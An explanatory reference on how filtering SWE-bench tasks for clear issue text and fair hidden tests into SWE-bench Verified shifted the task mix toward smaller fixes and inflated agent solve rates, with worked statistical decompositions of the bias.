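# Selection bias when agent tasks are filtered for clarity and valid tests

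## What filtering agent tasks means and how it can mislead

An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools in a loop, reading files, running commands and choosing each next step based on the results. Researchers measure agents with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for deciding whether an attempt succeeded. The main result is usually the solve rate, the share of tasks (or of repeated attempts at one task) that an agent completes.

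Benchmark makers often take their tasks from records of real work. Some of these tasks have instructions that leave out something essential, and some have graders that mark correct answers wrong. The makers therefore filter out tasks that reviewers or automatic checks judge unclear, unfairly graded or unsolvable. The remaining tasks form the verified subset.

Filtering makes each result easier to trust, but it can also change what the overall solve rate measures. If the removed tasks tend to be long and intricate, the remaining set has a different mix of easy, medium and hard tasks. An agent's solve rate on that set may then overstate how well it would do at the work the tasks came from.

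### How a test-graded task works

SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs, is a good example of how filtering works. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built it from GitHub, a site where many programmers share code. A project's code is stored in a repository. Users report bugs or request features in public tickets called issues, and programmers propose changes in pull requests, which the project's maintainers may merge into the code.

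The researchers gathered 93,139 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept the 11,407 that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's test files. They then ran the tests before and after each fix, and dropped a candidate if the code would not install or run, or if no test went from failing to passing. That left 2,294 tasks.

For each task, the agent gets only the text of the issue and the repository as it stood just before the fix. Other benchmarks add lists of requirements or notes on interfaces. The issue text averages 195 words and the codebase 438,000 lines. The agent edits the code and submits its changes.

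The grader applies the agent's changes to a clean copy of the repository and runs automated tests hidden from the agent. Some tests come from the pull request that originally fixed the issue. They failed before that fix and passed after it, so the agent's changes must make them pass too. Other tests passed both before and after the fix and must keep passing, which guards against a repair that breaks something else. The median task has 51 tests of this second kind. Every test in both groups must pass, with no partial credit.

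Grading with tests takes little effort and doesn't depend on a grader's judgment. But a programmer who already had one solution wrote the tests to match it. OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions*, the guide for people who later screened the benchmark, warns that such tests may be a poor fit for other valid solutions.

### A correct fix that fails

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) works through task 14520 from scikit-learn, a Python library for machine learning. The task's only specification is a message from a user who has noticed that a text-processing function accepts an argument named "copy" but ignores it, because the code fixes the value at False. The user links to the relevant lines and asks whether they are missing something.

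A programmer could reasonably make the "copy" argument work, delete it because nobody had been getting any use from it, or leave it in place for now with a warning that it does nothing and will be removed. The maintainers chose the warning, and the hidden test accepts only that. The test calls the function with "copy" switched on and checks for a deprecation warning, Python's standard notice that a feature is going to be removed. The text of the warning has to match the maintainers' wording, including the version in which the deprecation began and the version in which the argument will be removed.

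An agent that makes the argument work therefore fails, as does one that thinks to add a warning but words it differently. OpenAI points out that the maintainers settled the wording in a pull request discussion that the agent cannot read.

### Three reasons for a failure

An agent can fail a task because it lacks the skill, for example by searching the wrong file, misreading the logic, or breaking a neighbouring feature. Benchmarks are meant to detect this kind of failure.

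A task can also be underspecified, meaning that its specification omits something that the hidden tests require and that a competent worker could not infer. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives an example from sympy, a library for symbolic mathematics. One pull request repaired three separate faults in one function. The task text describes only one of them, but the tests check all three, so an agent that repairs only the described fault fails. The condition about inference matters because many vague tickets become clear once a programmer has read the surrounding code, and a reviewer who looks only at the ticket will reject too many of them.

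A test may also reject correct work. In a task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, a user wants the program's class diagrams to show type information. The hidden tests import a helper function named "get_annotation", which the issue never mentions. If a working solution gives its helper a different name, the tests crash before they check anything. Such tests are overly strict, meaning they reject some correct solutions because they require details that the specification leaves open. Jimenez and colleagues had foreseen this problem and removed tasks whose tests called functions or classes that first appeared in the fix, but the pylint task passed both that filter and a later human screening.

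Underspecified issues and overly strict tests overlap. OpenAI's screening guide uses the scikit-learn task as an example of both a vague issue and badly matched tests. Faulty set-ups also cause unfair failures, since the wrong Python version can make a test fail whatever the agent wrote. Weak tests have the opposite effect, inflating scores by accepting some wrong or incomplete solutions.

Filtering aims to remove failures caused by omissions in the task or overly strict tests, and to leave those caused by lack of skill. The goal, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, is "that task failures reflect genuine model limitations". The best-known attempt is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks that software developers judged clear and fairly tested. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026 after finding flawed tests and signs that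 models had seen the answers in training.

Defects are probably not spread evenly across tasks. If each requirement in a task had a 5% chance of missing from the issue text, independently of the others, a small repair with two requirements would have a complete specification about 90% of the time, while a large change with twenty would have one about 36% of the time. Real omissions are not independent, and reviewers accept some of them, but it is plausible that a filter can remove mostly difficult tasks even when difficulty is not one of its criteria.

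### Biased with respect to what?

Selection bias is the error in a score that arises because the kept tasks differ systematically from the work they are meant to represent. Applying this definition requires stating what that work is. For a filtered benchmark, it could be every task the makers collected, only the fair tasks among them, or the work that people do.

An invented example shows how much the choice matters. In a pool of 100 collected tasks, 50 are easy and 50 are hard. Ten of the easy tasks and 30 of the hard ones are defective, and no agent can pass them. A perfect filter removes only these 40, leaving 60 fair tasks, of which 40 are easy and 20 are hard. Agent A solves 80% of the fair easy tasks and 20% of the fair hard ones. Agent B solves 70% of the fair easy tasks and 35% of the fair hard ones.

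Suppose also that half of the work is easy and half is hard, and that on the job someone supplies the missing detail when asked and accepts any correct repair. The agents then succeed on the formerly defective tasks as often as on fair tasks of the same difficulty.

| What the score is meant to represent | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Every collected task | 36% | 35% |
| Every fair task (the verified subset) | 60% | 58% |
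| The work people do | 50% | 52.5% |

Agent A's 60% on the verified subset is accurate for fair tasks, but it is 24 points too high for the collected pool and 10 points too high for the job. Agent B outperforms A on the job despite trailing on the verified subset, because B is stronger on the hard tasks, which the filter made rarer.

The gap between an agent's solve rate on the verified subset and its solve rate on the work is a sum over difficulty levels. Each level contributes its share of the kept set minus its share of the work, multiplied by the agent's solve rate at that level. For agent A, the easy tasks contribute (2/3 − 1/2) × 80, about 13.3 points, and the hard ones (1/3 − 1/2) × 20, about −3.3, for a gap of 10 points. This assumes that the agent does equally well on kept and removed tasks of the same difficulty, once somebody has repaired the removed ones. The bias depends on both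 the agent and the task set, so an agent that solved hard tasks as often as easy ones would show none.

The 24-point gap from the collected pool is mostly the intended effect of the filter. No agent could have solved the 40 defective tasks, so the 36% score on the full pool understates skill and is useful mainly for comparison with older scores on that pool.

A filter can also wrongly remove fair tasks. If the reviewers in the example are a little too strict, they might also reject ten of the 20 fair hard tasks, perhaps because a long ticket gives them more to object to. Agent A would then score 34 out of 50, or 68%, which is eight points higher than its score on all the fair tasks.

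The work people do is the hardest target to estimate because the collected pool was never a representative sample of it. SWE-bench kept about 2.5% of the pull requests its makers gathered. Django, a framework for building websites, supplied 18% of the pull requests and 37% of the finished tasks, so mechanical rules alone had changed the mix before any human reviewed it. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, argue that requiring merged changes with new tests "heavily favors small, isolated bugs". They consider the later human screening necessary but still describe its result as a somewhat biased subset of real-world coding.

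### Two ways for a test to go wrong

Exam designers have older terms for this problem. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), Samuel Messick described two main threats to the validity of a test score.

A test can mislead by measuring something irrelevant. Messick's example is a test of subject knowledge with needlessly heavy reading, on which weak readers score badly in a subject they know. He calls this irrelevant difficulty, and the exact warning text in the scikit-learn task is a clear example. There is also irrelevant easiness, when stray clues or familiar material let someone succeed without the ability in question. OpenAI found this in a Django task whose tests need a parameter that the issue does not explicitly request. Skill alone could not overcome that obstacle, but GPT-5.2 got past it from memory, recalling in its written reasoning roughly which Django release had introduced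 the parameter.

The other threat is that the test leaves out part of what it should measure, as a driving test held only in empty car parks would. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), on benchmarks for language models, uses the term content validity for whether the tasks represent all the important aspects of the thing being measured.

Removing a defective task removes some irrelevant difficulty, but it may also remove a kind of work that the remaining tasks don't cover. The scikit-learn task contains both. It involves guessing the wording of a sentence in a discussion the agent cannot read, which is not part of anyone's job. It also involves deciding whether to repair or retire a useless argument, which is an ordinary part of maintaining a library.

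Whether such judgment is relevant depends on what the score is for. Messick makes the same point about mathematics, where skill in communicating ideas may be a nuisance in a test of mathematical knowledge but is a proper part of a broader ability that includes explaining one's reasoning. Similarly, working out what a vague ticket requires is noise in a test of writing code to clear instructions, but a large part of the job in a test of handling a maintainer's queue of tickets.

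### Reliable grading and realistic tasks

Reliability is how consistently grading gives the same verdict on work of the same quality. Rerunning a test on the same patch is not enough to establish it. The scikit-learn test gives the same result on a given patch every time, yet it passes the maintainers' solution and fails an equally good one. Removing tasks with strict tests or unstable set-ups improves reliability, and this is the strongest argument for filtering.

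Ecological validity is how closely the tasks and their grading resemble the conditions of real work. The standard set-up departs from those conditions because OpenAI's guide told reviewers to imagine an engineer who has the issue text and the code but cannot ask for clarification. Real contributors can and do ask. OpenAI itself traces many defects to the long exchanges between maintainers and contributors that produced the issues and pull requests. The filter may therefore remove a ticket that would be workable in a real project, where a contributor could ask for the missing information.

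High reliability does not make up for this. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in language-model evaluation, notes that a benchmark can repeatedly produce the same score while systematically covering too little of what it is meant to measure. The survey also cites a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, in which 27% of the benchmarks relied at least partly on convenience sampling, meaning they used tasks that were easy to get, as clear tickets with matching tests are.

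Messick treats validity as a property of how people interpret a score, not of the test itself. In the invented example, the 60% is a sound measure of how often agent A completes clear, fairly tested repairs. Reading it as the share of a software team's tickets that agent A could take over requires more evidence, starting with a record of which tasks the filter removed and how hard they were.

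## How strict human screening changed the difficulty of SWE-bench

In August 2024 OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, 500 tasks selected from the SWE-bench tasks that passed human screening, along with the reviewers' annotations. OpenAI stopped using the benchmark in February 2026, but the screening still matters because other benchmark makers copied its rubric and the published numbers are detailed enough to work out which tasks a strict human filter removes.

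### What the reviewers did

OpenAI drew 1,699 of the 2,294 SWE-bench tasks at random and had 93 software developers experienced in Python review them. Candidates first had to pass a test based on 50 tasks that OpenAI's engineers had labelled with particular care. Reviewers did not need to know the projects beforehand, but they had time to read each codebase. Each task was labelled separately by three reviewers.

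Each reviewer first judged whether the issue text and the code alone were enough for a meaningful attempt. The reviewer then read the maintainers' fix and the hidden tests, and judged whether every reasonable solution would pass. Both answers went on a scale from 0 to 3, which OpenAI's guide defines roughly like this:

| Severity | Issue text | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | It is clear what a successful solution requires | They cover all possible solutions |
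| 1 | There are blanks to fill in, but a sensible interpretation exists | They cover most correct solutions but may miss unusual ones |
| 2 | It is vague, and a successful solution could look like several things | They work but may miss some perfectly reasonable solutions |
| 3 | It is almost impossible to understand without more information | They are too narrow or too broad, or check something other than the issue |

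OpenAI treated scores of 0 and 1 as minor and 2 and 3 as severe, and it used the worst of the three reviewers' scores for each question. A single score of 2 or 3 on either question therefore removed the task, as did a reviewer reporting any other major problem.

OpenAI gives one task that passed the screening as an example of a good one. A sympy user reports that the function kernS crashes on the expression (2*x)/(x-1) and includes code that reproduces the crash. The hidden test calls kernS on the same expression and checks the result. The request is hard to misread, and the test would probably accept any correct fix.

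Reviewers flagged 38.3% of the sample for underspecified issue text and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. The screen removed 68.3% in all, about 1,160 tasks. Since the first two figures add up to 99.4%, at least 31.1% of the sample must have had severe labels on both questions, which is more than four in five of the tasks with unclear text. Only 7.2% of the sample was removed without a severe label on its tests, so most of the removed tasks would have been removed for their tests alone.

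OpenAI described the screening process as "likely to be overzealous", but accepted losing some good tasks so that it could be confident agents could feasibly solve the rest.

### Why long tasks fail more often

The more requirements a task has, the more likely it is that the issue text omits one, and a reviewer needs to find only one omission. The question about tests has a similar effect. A programmer can write a five-line repair in only a few sensible ways, but a rewritten module could have many different function names, defaults and error messages, and its tests have more places where they can require one particular choice. The rubric distinguishes "unusual" solutions from "perfectly reasonable" ones, and the more designs a reviewer can picture, the more likely it is that one will seem perfectly reasonable and yet fail the tests.

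*Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026), a reanalysis of OpenAI's public annotation file by researchers at Zhejiang University, found that tasks with unclear text or faulty tests tended to need larger fixes. It kept only the tasks on which all three reviewers agreed whether a problem was severe. Where all three found the text underspecified, the maintainers' fix changed 2.9 files and 74 lines on average, compared with 1.5 files and 26 lines where all three found it clear. The unclear issues were also shorter, at 156 words compared with 202. Where all three objected to the tests, the fix averaged 2.2 files and 78 lines, compared with 1.2 files and 14 lines where all three accepted them.

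Size still only roughly predicts which tasks reviewers will reject. The reanalysis tested how well individual surface features, such as the length of the text or of the fix, separate flagged tasks from accepted ones. Given one flagged task and one accepted task, the best feature ranks them correctly 77% of the time, and the worst does no better than chance.

The pattern also reverses in Multi-SWE-bench, which collects similar tasks in seven other programming languages. The same researchers analysed its annotations and found that underspecified tasks had smaller fixes than clear ones (98 lines against 140), and that tasks with inadequate tests had smaller fixes than those with adequate tests. The reason is unclear. The projects, languages and reviewers all differed from those in SWE-bench, and the fixes were much larger throughout. Reviewers' tendency to reject longer tasks is well supported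 for SWE-bench, but it may not carry over to every benchmark screened this way.

### What the worst of three labels does

Using the worst of three reviewers' labels can widen any difference in how often reviewers wrongly flag short and long tasks. Suppose, using invented rates, that each reviewer independently makes the mistake of flagging 10% of fair short tasks and 25% of fair long ones. The screen then removes 27% of the fair short tasks (1 − 0.9³) and 58% of the fair long ones (1 − 0.75³).

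The rule's advantage appears when the model also includes defective tasks. Suppose each reviewer notices a defect 60% of the time.

| Rule for removing a task (model, not data) | Fair short tasks lost | Fair long tasks lost | Defective tasks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| The only reviewer flags it | 10% | 25% | 60% |
| At least two of three flag it | 3% | 16% | 65% |
| At least one of three flags it | 27% | 58% | 94% |

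A majority vote would keep most of the fair long tasks, but it would let a third of the defective ones through. OpenAI chose to catch defects. That choice is reasonable for estimating how often an agent can solve tasks like these, as long as the fair tasks removed by mistake resemble the ones that stay. In the model they don't, because OpenAI's rule wrongly removes long tasks twice as often as short ones.

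How well the model fits depends on how often the real reviewers disagreed. In *SPICE*, Oliva, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2025) measured the OpenAI reviewers' agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The conventional minimum for usable labels is about 0.67. Alpha was 0.41 for the tests and 0.24 for the issue text (0.21 in another passage of the paper).

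Poor reviewing probably doesn't fully explain the low agreement between reviewers. In a study by Oliva and colleagues, seven software engineering researchers applied the same rubric to 840 other tasks, with two labels per task and about 880 hours of work. They began with a week of calibration and met at least weekly to discuss conflicts, but their agreement stayed below the threshold every week. It was lowest on the tests of SQLGlot, a project whose subject they did not know well, and higher on a project they had already discussed at length. Reviewers who know a codebase can fill gaps in a ticket that would seem disqualifying to an outsider, but OpenAI's rules did not require that knowledge.

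In the reanalysis, at least one reviewer flagged the text of about 650 tasks, but all three flagged it for only 61, so most of these flags rested on the judgment of one or two reviewers. At least one reviewer flagged the tests of about 1,040 tasks, and all three flagged them for 321. If the reviewers had flagged tasks at random, they would have agreed unanimously on about six tasks for the text and 33 for the tests, so they clearly agreed more often than chance would predict.

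These counts and the alpha values give a rough estimate of how often only one of the three reviewers objected. This was the case for about 400 to 460 of the 650 flags on the text, or most of them, and about 340 to 440 of the 1,040 flags on the tests.

A lone objection may still be right, since one careful reader may notice a flaw that two others missed. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* re-examined the 660 tasks whose tests all three reviewers had accepted and discarded 148, about one in five, mostly because the tests demanded an exact error message that the issue never gave. The strict rule therefore removed tasks over single objections that may have been mistaken, and still let many overly strict tests through, as OpenAI's 2026 audit later confirmed.

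*Multi-SWE-bench* (2025) followed OpenAI's guidelines but combined labels differently, assigning two reviewers to each task and having them agree on one label. It kept 1,632 of 2,456 tasks (66%), while OpenAI's screen passed 32%. The tasks differ too much to attribute the whole gap to how the labels were combined. But a reviewer who has to defend an objection to a colleague can withdraw it, and OpenAI's procedure gave reviewers no such opportunity.

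### Difficulty before and after

Reviewers also estimated how long each task would take an experienced engineer, using four time bands. OpenAI used these estimates to choose the final 500 tasks from those that passed screening, but not in the screening itself. It included as many tasks of over an hour as possible, then chose the rest at random from the shorter ones.

*SWE-bench Multimodal* (2024), which introduces a companion benchmark of JavaScript tasks with images, reports the exact share of each band. The survival rates in the last column are estimates from those shares.

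| Estimated time to fix | Original sample (1,699 tasks) | SWE-bench Verified (500 tasks) | Estimated survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 24.5% | 38.8% | 51% |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 53.3% | 52.2% | 31% |
| 1 to 4 hours | 19.4% | 8.4% | 13% |
| Over 4 hours | 2.8% | 0.6% | 6% |

About 377 tasks in the original sample (22.2%) were estimated to take over an hour. If difficulty had not affected which tasks passed the screen, a random 500 of the survivors would have included about 111 of these long tasks. Verified contains only 45, even though OpenAI gave long tasks priority.

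Screening removed 68.3% of the 1,699 tasks, leaving about 539 for 500 places. If every long task that survived got a place, 45 of about 377 long tasks survived, or 12%. The other 494 or so survivors came from the roughly 1,322 shorter tasks, a survival rate of 37%. Estimating a rate for each of the two bands of shorter tasks also requires assuming that the 39 or so survivors left out were chosen at random from the shorter ones, as OpenAI's description implies.

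The estimate assumes that OpenAI used every long task that survived screening. OpenAI says it included as many as possible, but some could have been dropped for reasons it doesn't mention. However, only about 39 surviving tasks of any length went unused. Even if all of them had been long, 84 of 377 long tasks (22%) would have survived, compared with 34% of the shorter ones, so the bias would be smaller but still present.

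The totals behind this calculation match OpenAI's annotation file. Adding back the tasks that the Zhejiang researchers discarded during cleaning gives 1,049 tasks with no severe label on the text and 660 with none on the tests, or 61.7% and 38.8% of the sample. This is consistent with OpenAI's report that 38.3% of tasks were flagged for their text and 61.1% for their tests. The researchers' statistics cover the size of each fix but not the time estimates, so the survival rates by time band are still derived from published shares.

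The gap between 37% and 12% could arise even if each reviewer was only moderately stricter on longer tasks. If three reviewers judged independently, those rates would mean that each passed about 72% of the shorter tasks and 49% of the longer ones. Each reviewer would then have favoured shorter tasks by a factor of about 1.5, and requiring all three to approve would have raised that to about three. Real reviewers look at the same defects, so their judgments are not independent and the requirement would have widened the gap less than this. But most of the flags on the text were not unanimous, so it must have widened the gap somewhat.

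SWE-bench Lite is a useful comparison because it was designed to be easier than the full benchmark, at a time when agents solved very few of the full set's tasks. Its 300 tasks are more self-contained and mostly concern functional bugs. Of the 231 with time estimates, 6.1% were estimated to take over an hour and none over four hours. In Verified, 9.0% were estimated to take over an hour, and the share under 15 minutes was slightly higher than in Lite (38.8% against 37.7%).

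OpenAI stresses that Lite's makers picked easier tasks, while its own reviewers removed infeasible ones to make Verified. This difference matters for judging whether the removals were justified, but the two subsets ended up with almost the same difficulty mix. The shift toward easier tasks accounts for part of the rise in scores when agents moved from the full benchmark to Verified.

### How far to trust the time estimates

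The four bands are based on reviewers' estimates rather than measured times, and those estimates were somewhat hypothetical. OpenAI told reviewers to imagine an engineer who had already spent a few hours getting to know the codebase. If the issue was too ambiguous to solve, they were to assume that somebody had clarified what the solution should do. The form also asked for the estimate only after the reviewer had read the maintainers' fix, which tends to make a problem look quicker to solve.

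METR, a research organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, tested the time estimates directly. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), it had engineers work on six tasks from Verified. Four had been estimated to take under 15 minutes, but they took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes, so only one estimate was right and two of the tasks belonged in the band for one to four hours. METR had converted the under-15-minute band to a typical time of 3.9 minutes, but the engineers' typical time was 32.9 minutes. It concluded that the estimates are probably least accurate for the shortest tasks.

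Four tasks are very few, and Brand and Denain point out that METR's whole sample is about 1% of the benchmark. They add that nobody specified how well the engineers knew the projects, which matters because the estimates assume some familiarity. They also found that fixes in the longer time bands change more code. In Verified, the average fix is 5 lines in the shortest band, 14 in the next and 50 in the band for one to four hours. The labels therefore seem to order tasks sensibly but understate how long they take. It is probably too strong to say that nine in ten Verified tasks take under an hour, but the sample and the verified subset use the same scale, so a uniform understatement would not create the gap between them.

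If errors in the time estimates varied with the clarity of the task, though, they could create a false link between length and removal. *SWE-bench Multimodal* reports an exercise in which its own team sorted 100 of its tasks into the same four time bands and then discussed what had influenced them. The team tended to give lower estimates when the problem statement was detailed and included code to reproduce the fault. If OpenAI's reviewers did the same, they would have given a vague ticket a longer estimate as well as a severe label, even though they were told to imagine it clarified. Some of the "long" tasks that the screen removed would then have been short tasks with poor descriptions, and the survival rates above would exaggerate the effect of length.

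The time estimates also depended on the size of the fix. Of the 13 JavaScript tasks in the shortest band, 12 had fixes of ten lines or fewer, and an automatically generated file inflated the thirteenth. All six tasks in the longest band had fixes of at least 186 lines. The three labellers also agreed well, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Estimating time may be easier than deciding whether a ticket is clear, although these labellers had made the benchmark and shared an understanding of what they were looking for.

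### Counting files instead

The number of files in the maintainers' fix is a cruder measure of difficulty, but it doesn't depend on reviewers' opinions. Ganhotra's *SWE-Bench Verified real-world SWE tasks* counts these files for three sets of tasks: the large collection that SWE-bench's makers released for training models, the full test set of 2,294 tasks, and Verified.

| Set | Tasks counted | Fix changes more than one file | Fix changes four or more files |
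|---|---|---|---|
| Training set | 17,660 | 50.3% | 18.2% |
| Full test set | 2,294 | 24.9% | 6.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 14.2% | 2.0% |

The differences between the full SWE-bench test set and Verified reflect the human screen. A random sample of 500 tasks from the full set would include about 124 with fixes that change several files, while Verified has 71. The share of tasks that needed changes to four or more files fell most sharply, to less than a third of its earlier level, leaving ten in Verified.

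The screen favoured smaller tasks, though the bias is somewhat smaller when measured by the number of files changed than by the time estimates. An estimated 423 of the 1,699 reviewed tasks had fixes in several files. About 17% of those ended up in Verified, compared with about 34% of the tasks with fixes in one file, a factor of two. The time estimates give 12% for longer tasks and 34% for shorter ones, a factor of nearly three. The difference may come from vague tasks receiving inflated time estimates. It may also arise because file count is a rough measure of difficulty, since a trivial change can span two files and a very difficult one can be confined to a single file. That would make the bias look smaller than it is.

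Ganhotra treats the training set as the better picture of real programming and concludes that Verified does not represent it. His 50.3% figure for training tasks that involve several files leaves out 1,348 of the 19,008 tasks, which his software could not read. Depending on what those contain, the true share lies between 47% and 54%, so the gap with Verified remains either way. He also tried excluding all changes to more than five files, because he did not consider them everyday work, and 44.6% of the remaining training tasks still involved several files.

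### What the pool had already lost

The fall from 50.3% to 24.9% happened before OpenAI's reviewers looked at any tasks. For the test set, Jimenez and colleagues kept only merged changes that came with tests. They drew the training set from other Python projects and did not require tests. Requiring tests probably accounts for much of the fall, but some of it may come from the choice of projects, and the file counts don't show how much each contributed.

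Requiring a test that fails before a change and passes after it is likely to favour small jobs. A programmer can write such a test for a corrected return value, but not for a reorganised module that behaves exactly as before, because no test result should change. Changes to documentation, build scripts or performance often have no such test either. Requiring that maintainers merged the change also excludes stalled proposals, and large proposals have more points on which to stall.

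The pool therefore already contained few large changes. METR (2026) asked project maintainers to review agents' solutions to 95 tasks from Verified, for which the maintainers' own fixes averaged about 17 changed lines. The average was over 500 in an earlier METR study, which used pull requests that METR considered much more difficult. Neither set is a representative sample of software work, so the figure for a typical programming job could be far from both.

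Tasks built from merged changes can still be hard. Like SWE-bench, *SWE-bench Multimodal* turned pull requests into tasks with tests, but it discarded far more of them. It began with 134,866 pull requests from 17 JavaScript projects, converted 1,478 into candidate tasks, and kept the 643 whose tests ran and gave consistent results. Yet 44% of the 100 tasks it labelled were marked as taking over an hour, twice the share in the original SWE-bench sample.

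The human review in that project was much lighter. Its makers read the tasks themselves and removed the 24 of 643 (under 4%) that they considered unsolvable even with the images. They did not check whether every reasonable solution would pass the tests, so their set may contain many more unfair failures than Verified does. The comparison also does not isolate the effect of the strict rule, because the projects and the language differ. It shows, however, that a benchmark made from merged, tested changes can contain a large share of long tasks when its makers remove only those they cannot see how to solve.

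## How much of the higher score comes from easier tasks

When OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, it tested GPT-4o on both the full benchmark and the new subset. It tried several scaffolds, the software that controls what input a model gets and what happens to its output. The best was Agentless, which follows a fixed routine of finding the code to change, generating dozens of candidate repairs and picking one, partly by running tests. With Agentless, GPT-4o solved 16% of SWE-bench and 33.2% of Verified.

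The model and the scaffold stayed the same, so most of the 17.2-point rise probably comes from the choice of tasks. The reviewers may have removed tasks that no agent could pass, which would mean 16% understated GPT-4o's skill, but they may also have removed fair tasks that were hard, so 33.2% could overstate it. Current models score far higher, but mid-range scores like these are better for studying the filter, because an agent that solves nearly everything gets nearly the same score on any subset.

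### The gap as a covariance

A short formula links the gap to the filter. For every task in the full set, let R be 1 if the filter keeps the task and 0 if it doesn't, and let Y be 1 if the agent solves the task and 0 if it doesn't. Let f be the share of tasks that the filter keeps. Then:

(mean of Y over kept tasks) − (mean of Y over all tasks) = Cov(R, Y) / f

Cov(R, Y) is the share of tasks that are both kept and solved, minus the share kept (f) times the share solved. It is zero when the agent does equally well on kept and removed tasks, and positive when it does better on the kept ones. The solve rate on kept tasks minus the overall solve rate equals Cov(R, Y)/f, because the solve rate on kept tasks is the share both kept and solved, divided by f.

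In the invented example at the start of this reference, the filter kept 60 of the 100 tasks, and agent A solved 36, all among those 60. The covariance between a task being kept and agent A solving it is 0.36 − 0.60 × 0.36 = 0.144. Dividing by 0.60, the share of tasks kept, gives 0.24, which is the 24-point gap between agent A's scores on all the tasks (36%) and on the kept tasks (60%).

*Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (Meng, 2018) applies this formula to opinion polls, where the people who answer differ from the people who don't. It writes the formula as the product of three factors: the correlation between R and Y, the square root of (1 − f)/f, and the standard deviation of Y. For GPT-4o, Verified is 21.8% of the full set and the gap is 0.172, so the correlation between staying in the set and being solvable by GPT-4o is about 0.25. Meng estimated a correlation of only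 −0.005 for people reporting a Trump vote in a large 2016 survey. Because the electorate is so large, even that correlation made 2.3 million answers only about as accurate as a random sample of 400.

The formula requires no assumptions about how the filter works, but Meng warns that it is useful only where the recorded values can be trusted. Overly strict tests make the recorded scores unreliable, so the formula gives the exact gap in recorded scores but not the gap in skill.

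The covariance also depends on the agent. In *Agentless*, Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024) cleaned SWE-bench Lite shortly before OpenAI released Verified. They removed 51 of its 300 tasks because the issue text contained the exact fix, pointed to a wrong one or lacked necessary information, and they compared many systems on both versions. Agentless with GPT-4o went from 96 of 300 (32.0%) to 84 of 249 (33.7%), so it had solved 12 of the 51 removed tasks. SWE-agent with GPT-4 had also solved 12 of the 51, but this was a higher rate than on the remaining tasks, so its score fell from 18.0% to 16.9%. The filter removed both giveaways and unfair tasks, which had opposite effects on scores that partly cancelled out.

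A filter can even leave a harder set of tasks. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) needed tasks whose descriptions covered a fixed list of kinds of information, such as the desired behaviour and the steps to reproduce a bug. It kept 381 of the 1,229 tasks in Verified and SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark of longer tasks. It also ran one model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, three times on the original version of every task. The model solved 53.9% of the kept tasks and 63.0% of the removed ones, so its score on the kept set was 6.3 points lower than on the whole pool.

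The kept tasks also had larger fixes, averaging 134 lines compared with 94 for the removed tasks. This may be partly because a bug report needed five kinds of information to qualify and a feature request needed only three. Feature requests usually need larger changes, and they made up half of the kept tasks but 23% of the removed ones. The 6-point gap is a bias toward harder tasks by the definition used here, although Kim and colleagues conclude that their selection is not biased because the kept tasks are no easier. Their result doesn't apply directly to OpenAI's screen, because their pool had already been screened and their filter checked that descriptions were complete but did not check whether the tests were fair.

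### Separating the difficulty mix from the solve rates

The covariance gives the size of the gap but not its cause. Demographers have a similar problem when they compare death rates in two countries, since one country may have a higher rate only because its people are older. They divide each population into age groups, then calculate how much of the difference comes from the mix of ages and how much from the death rates at each age.

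The same method works for difficulty groups. Suppose a group makes up a share w of the full set and a share v of Verified, and the agent solves p of the group's tasks in the full set and q of them in Verified. The group's contribution to the rise is:

vq − wp = (v − w)(p + q)/2 + (q − p)(v + w)/2

The first term is the part of the rise due to the changed mix of tasks, and the second is the part due to the changed solve rate. Each change is weighted by the average of the other quantity across the two sets, so the terms summed over all groups equal the whole rise.

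Ganhotra counted the successes of OpenHands CodeAct v2.1, an open-source agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, separately for tasks where the maintainers' fix changed one file and tasks where it changed several. The 53% on Verified matches the developers' figure in *OpenHands CodeAct 2.1* (Neubig and Wang, 2024).

| Files changed by the fix | Solved, full set | Solved, Verified | Points from the mix | Points from solve rates |
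|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 602 of 1,723 (34.9%) | 247 of 429 (57.6%) | +4.9 | +18.2 |
| Several | 72 of 571 (12.6%) | 18 of 71 (25.4%) | −2.0 | +2.5 |
| All tasks | 674 of 2,294 (29.4%) | 265 of 500 (53.0%) | +2.9 | +20.7 |

The share of tasks with one-file fixes rose by 10.7 points, from 75.1% of the full set to 85.8% of Verified. The agent's average solve rate on these tasks across the two sets was 46.3%, so their larger share added 4.9 points to the score. The smaller share of tasks with fixes in several files subtracted 2.0 points. The change in mix therefore accounts for 2.9 points of the 23.6-point rise, or about an eighth. Using only the full set's solve rates as weights gives 2.4 points, and using only Verified's gives 3.4, so the choice of weights matters little.

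More of the rise might come from the mix of tasks if difficulty is measured by reviewers' time estimates, since the share of tasks under 15 minutes rose from 24.5% to 38.8%. OpenAI compared solve rates by time band only as an average over all its scaffolds, so the same calculation isn't possible for Agentless alone. But Agentless's two overall scores do set a ceiling on the mix's effect.

The mix of tasks accounts for the most points if GPT-4o solved only tasks in the shortest band. It would then have solved about 65% of them in the full set (16 ÷ 24.5) and 86% in Verified (33.2 ÷ 38.8). Multiplying the average of those rates by the 14.3-point increase in the band's share of tasks gives 10.8 points. Even then, more than six of the 17.2 points come from higher solve rates within the bands. If GPT-4o also solved some longer tasks, as is more plausible, the mix would account for much less than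 10.8 points.

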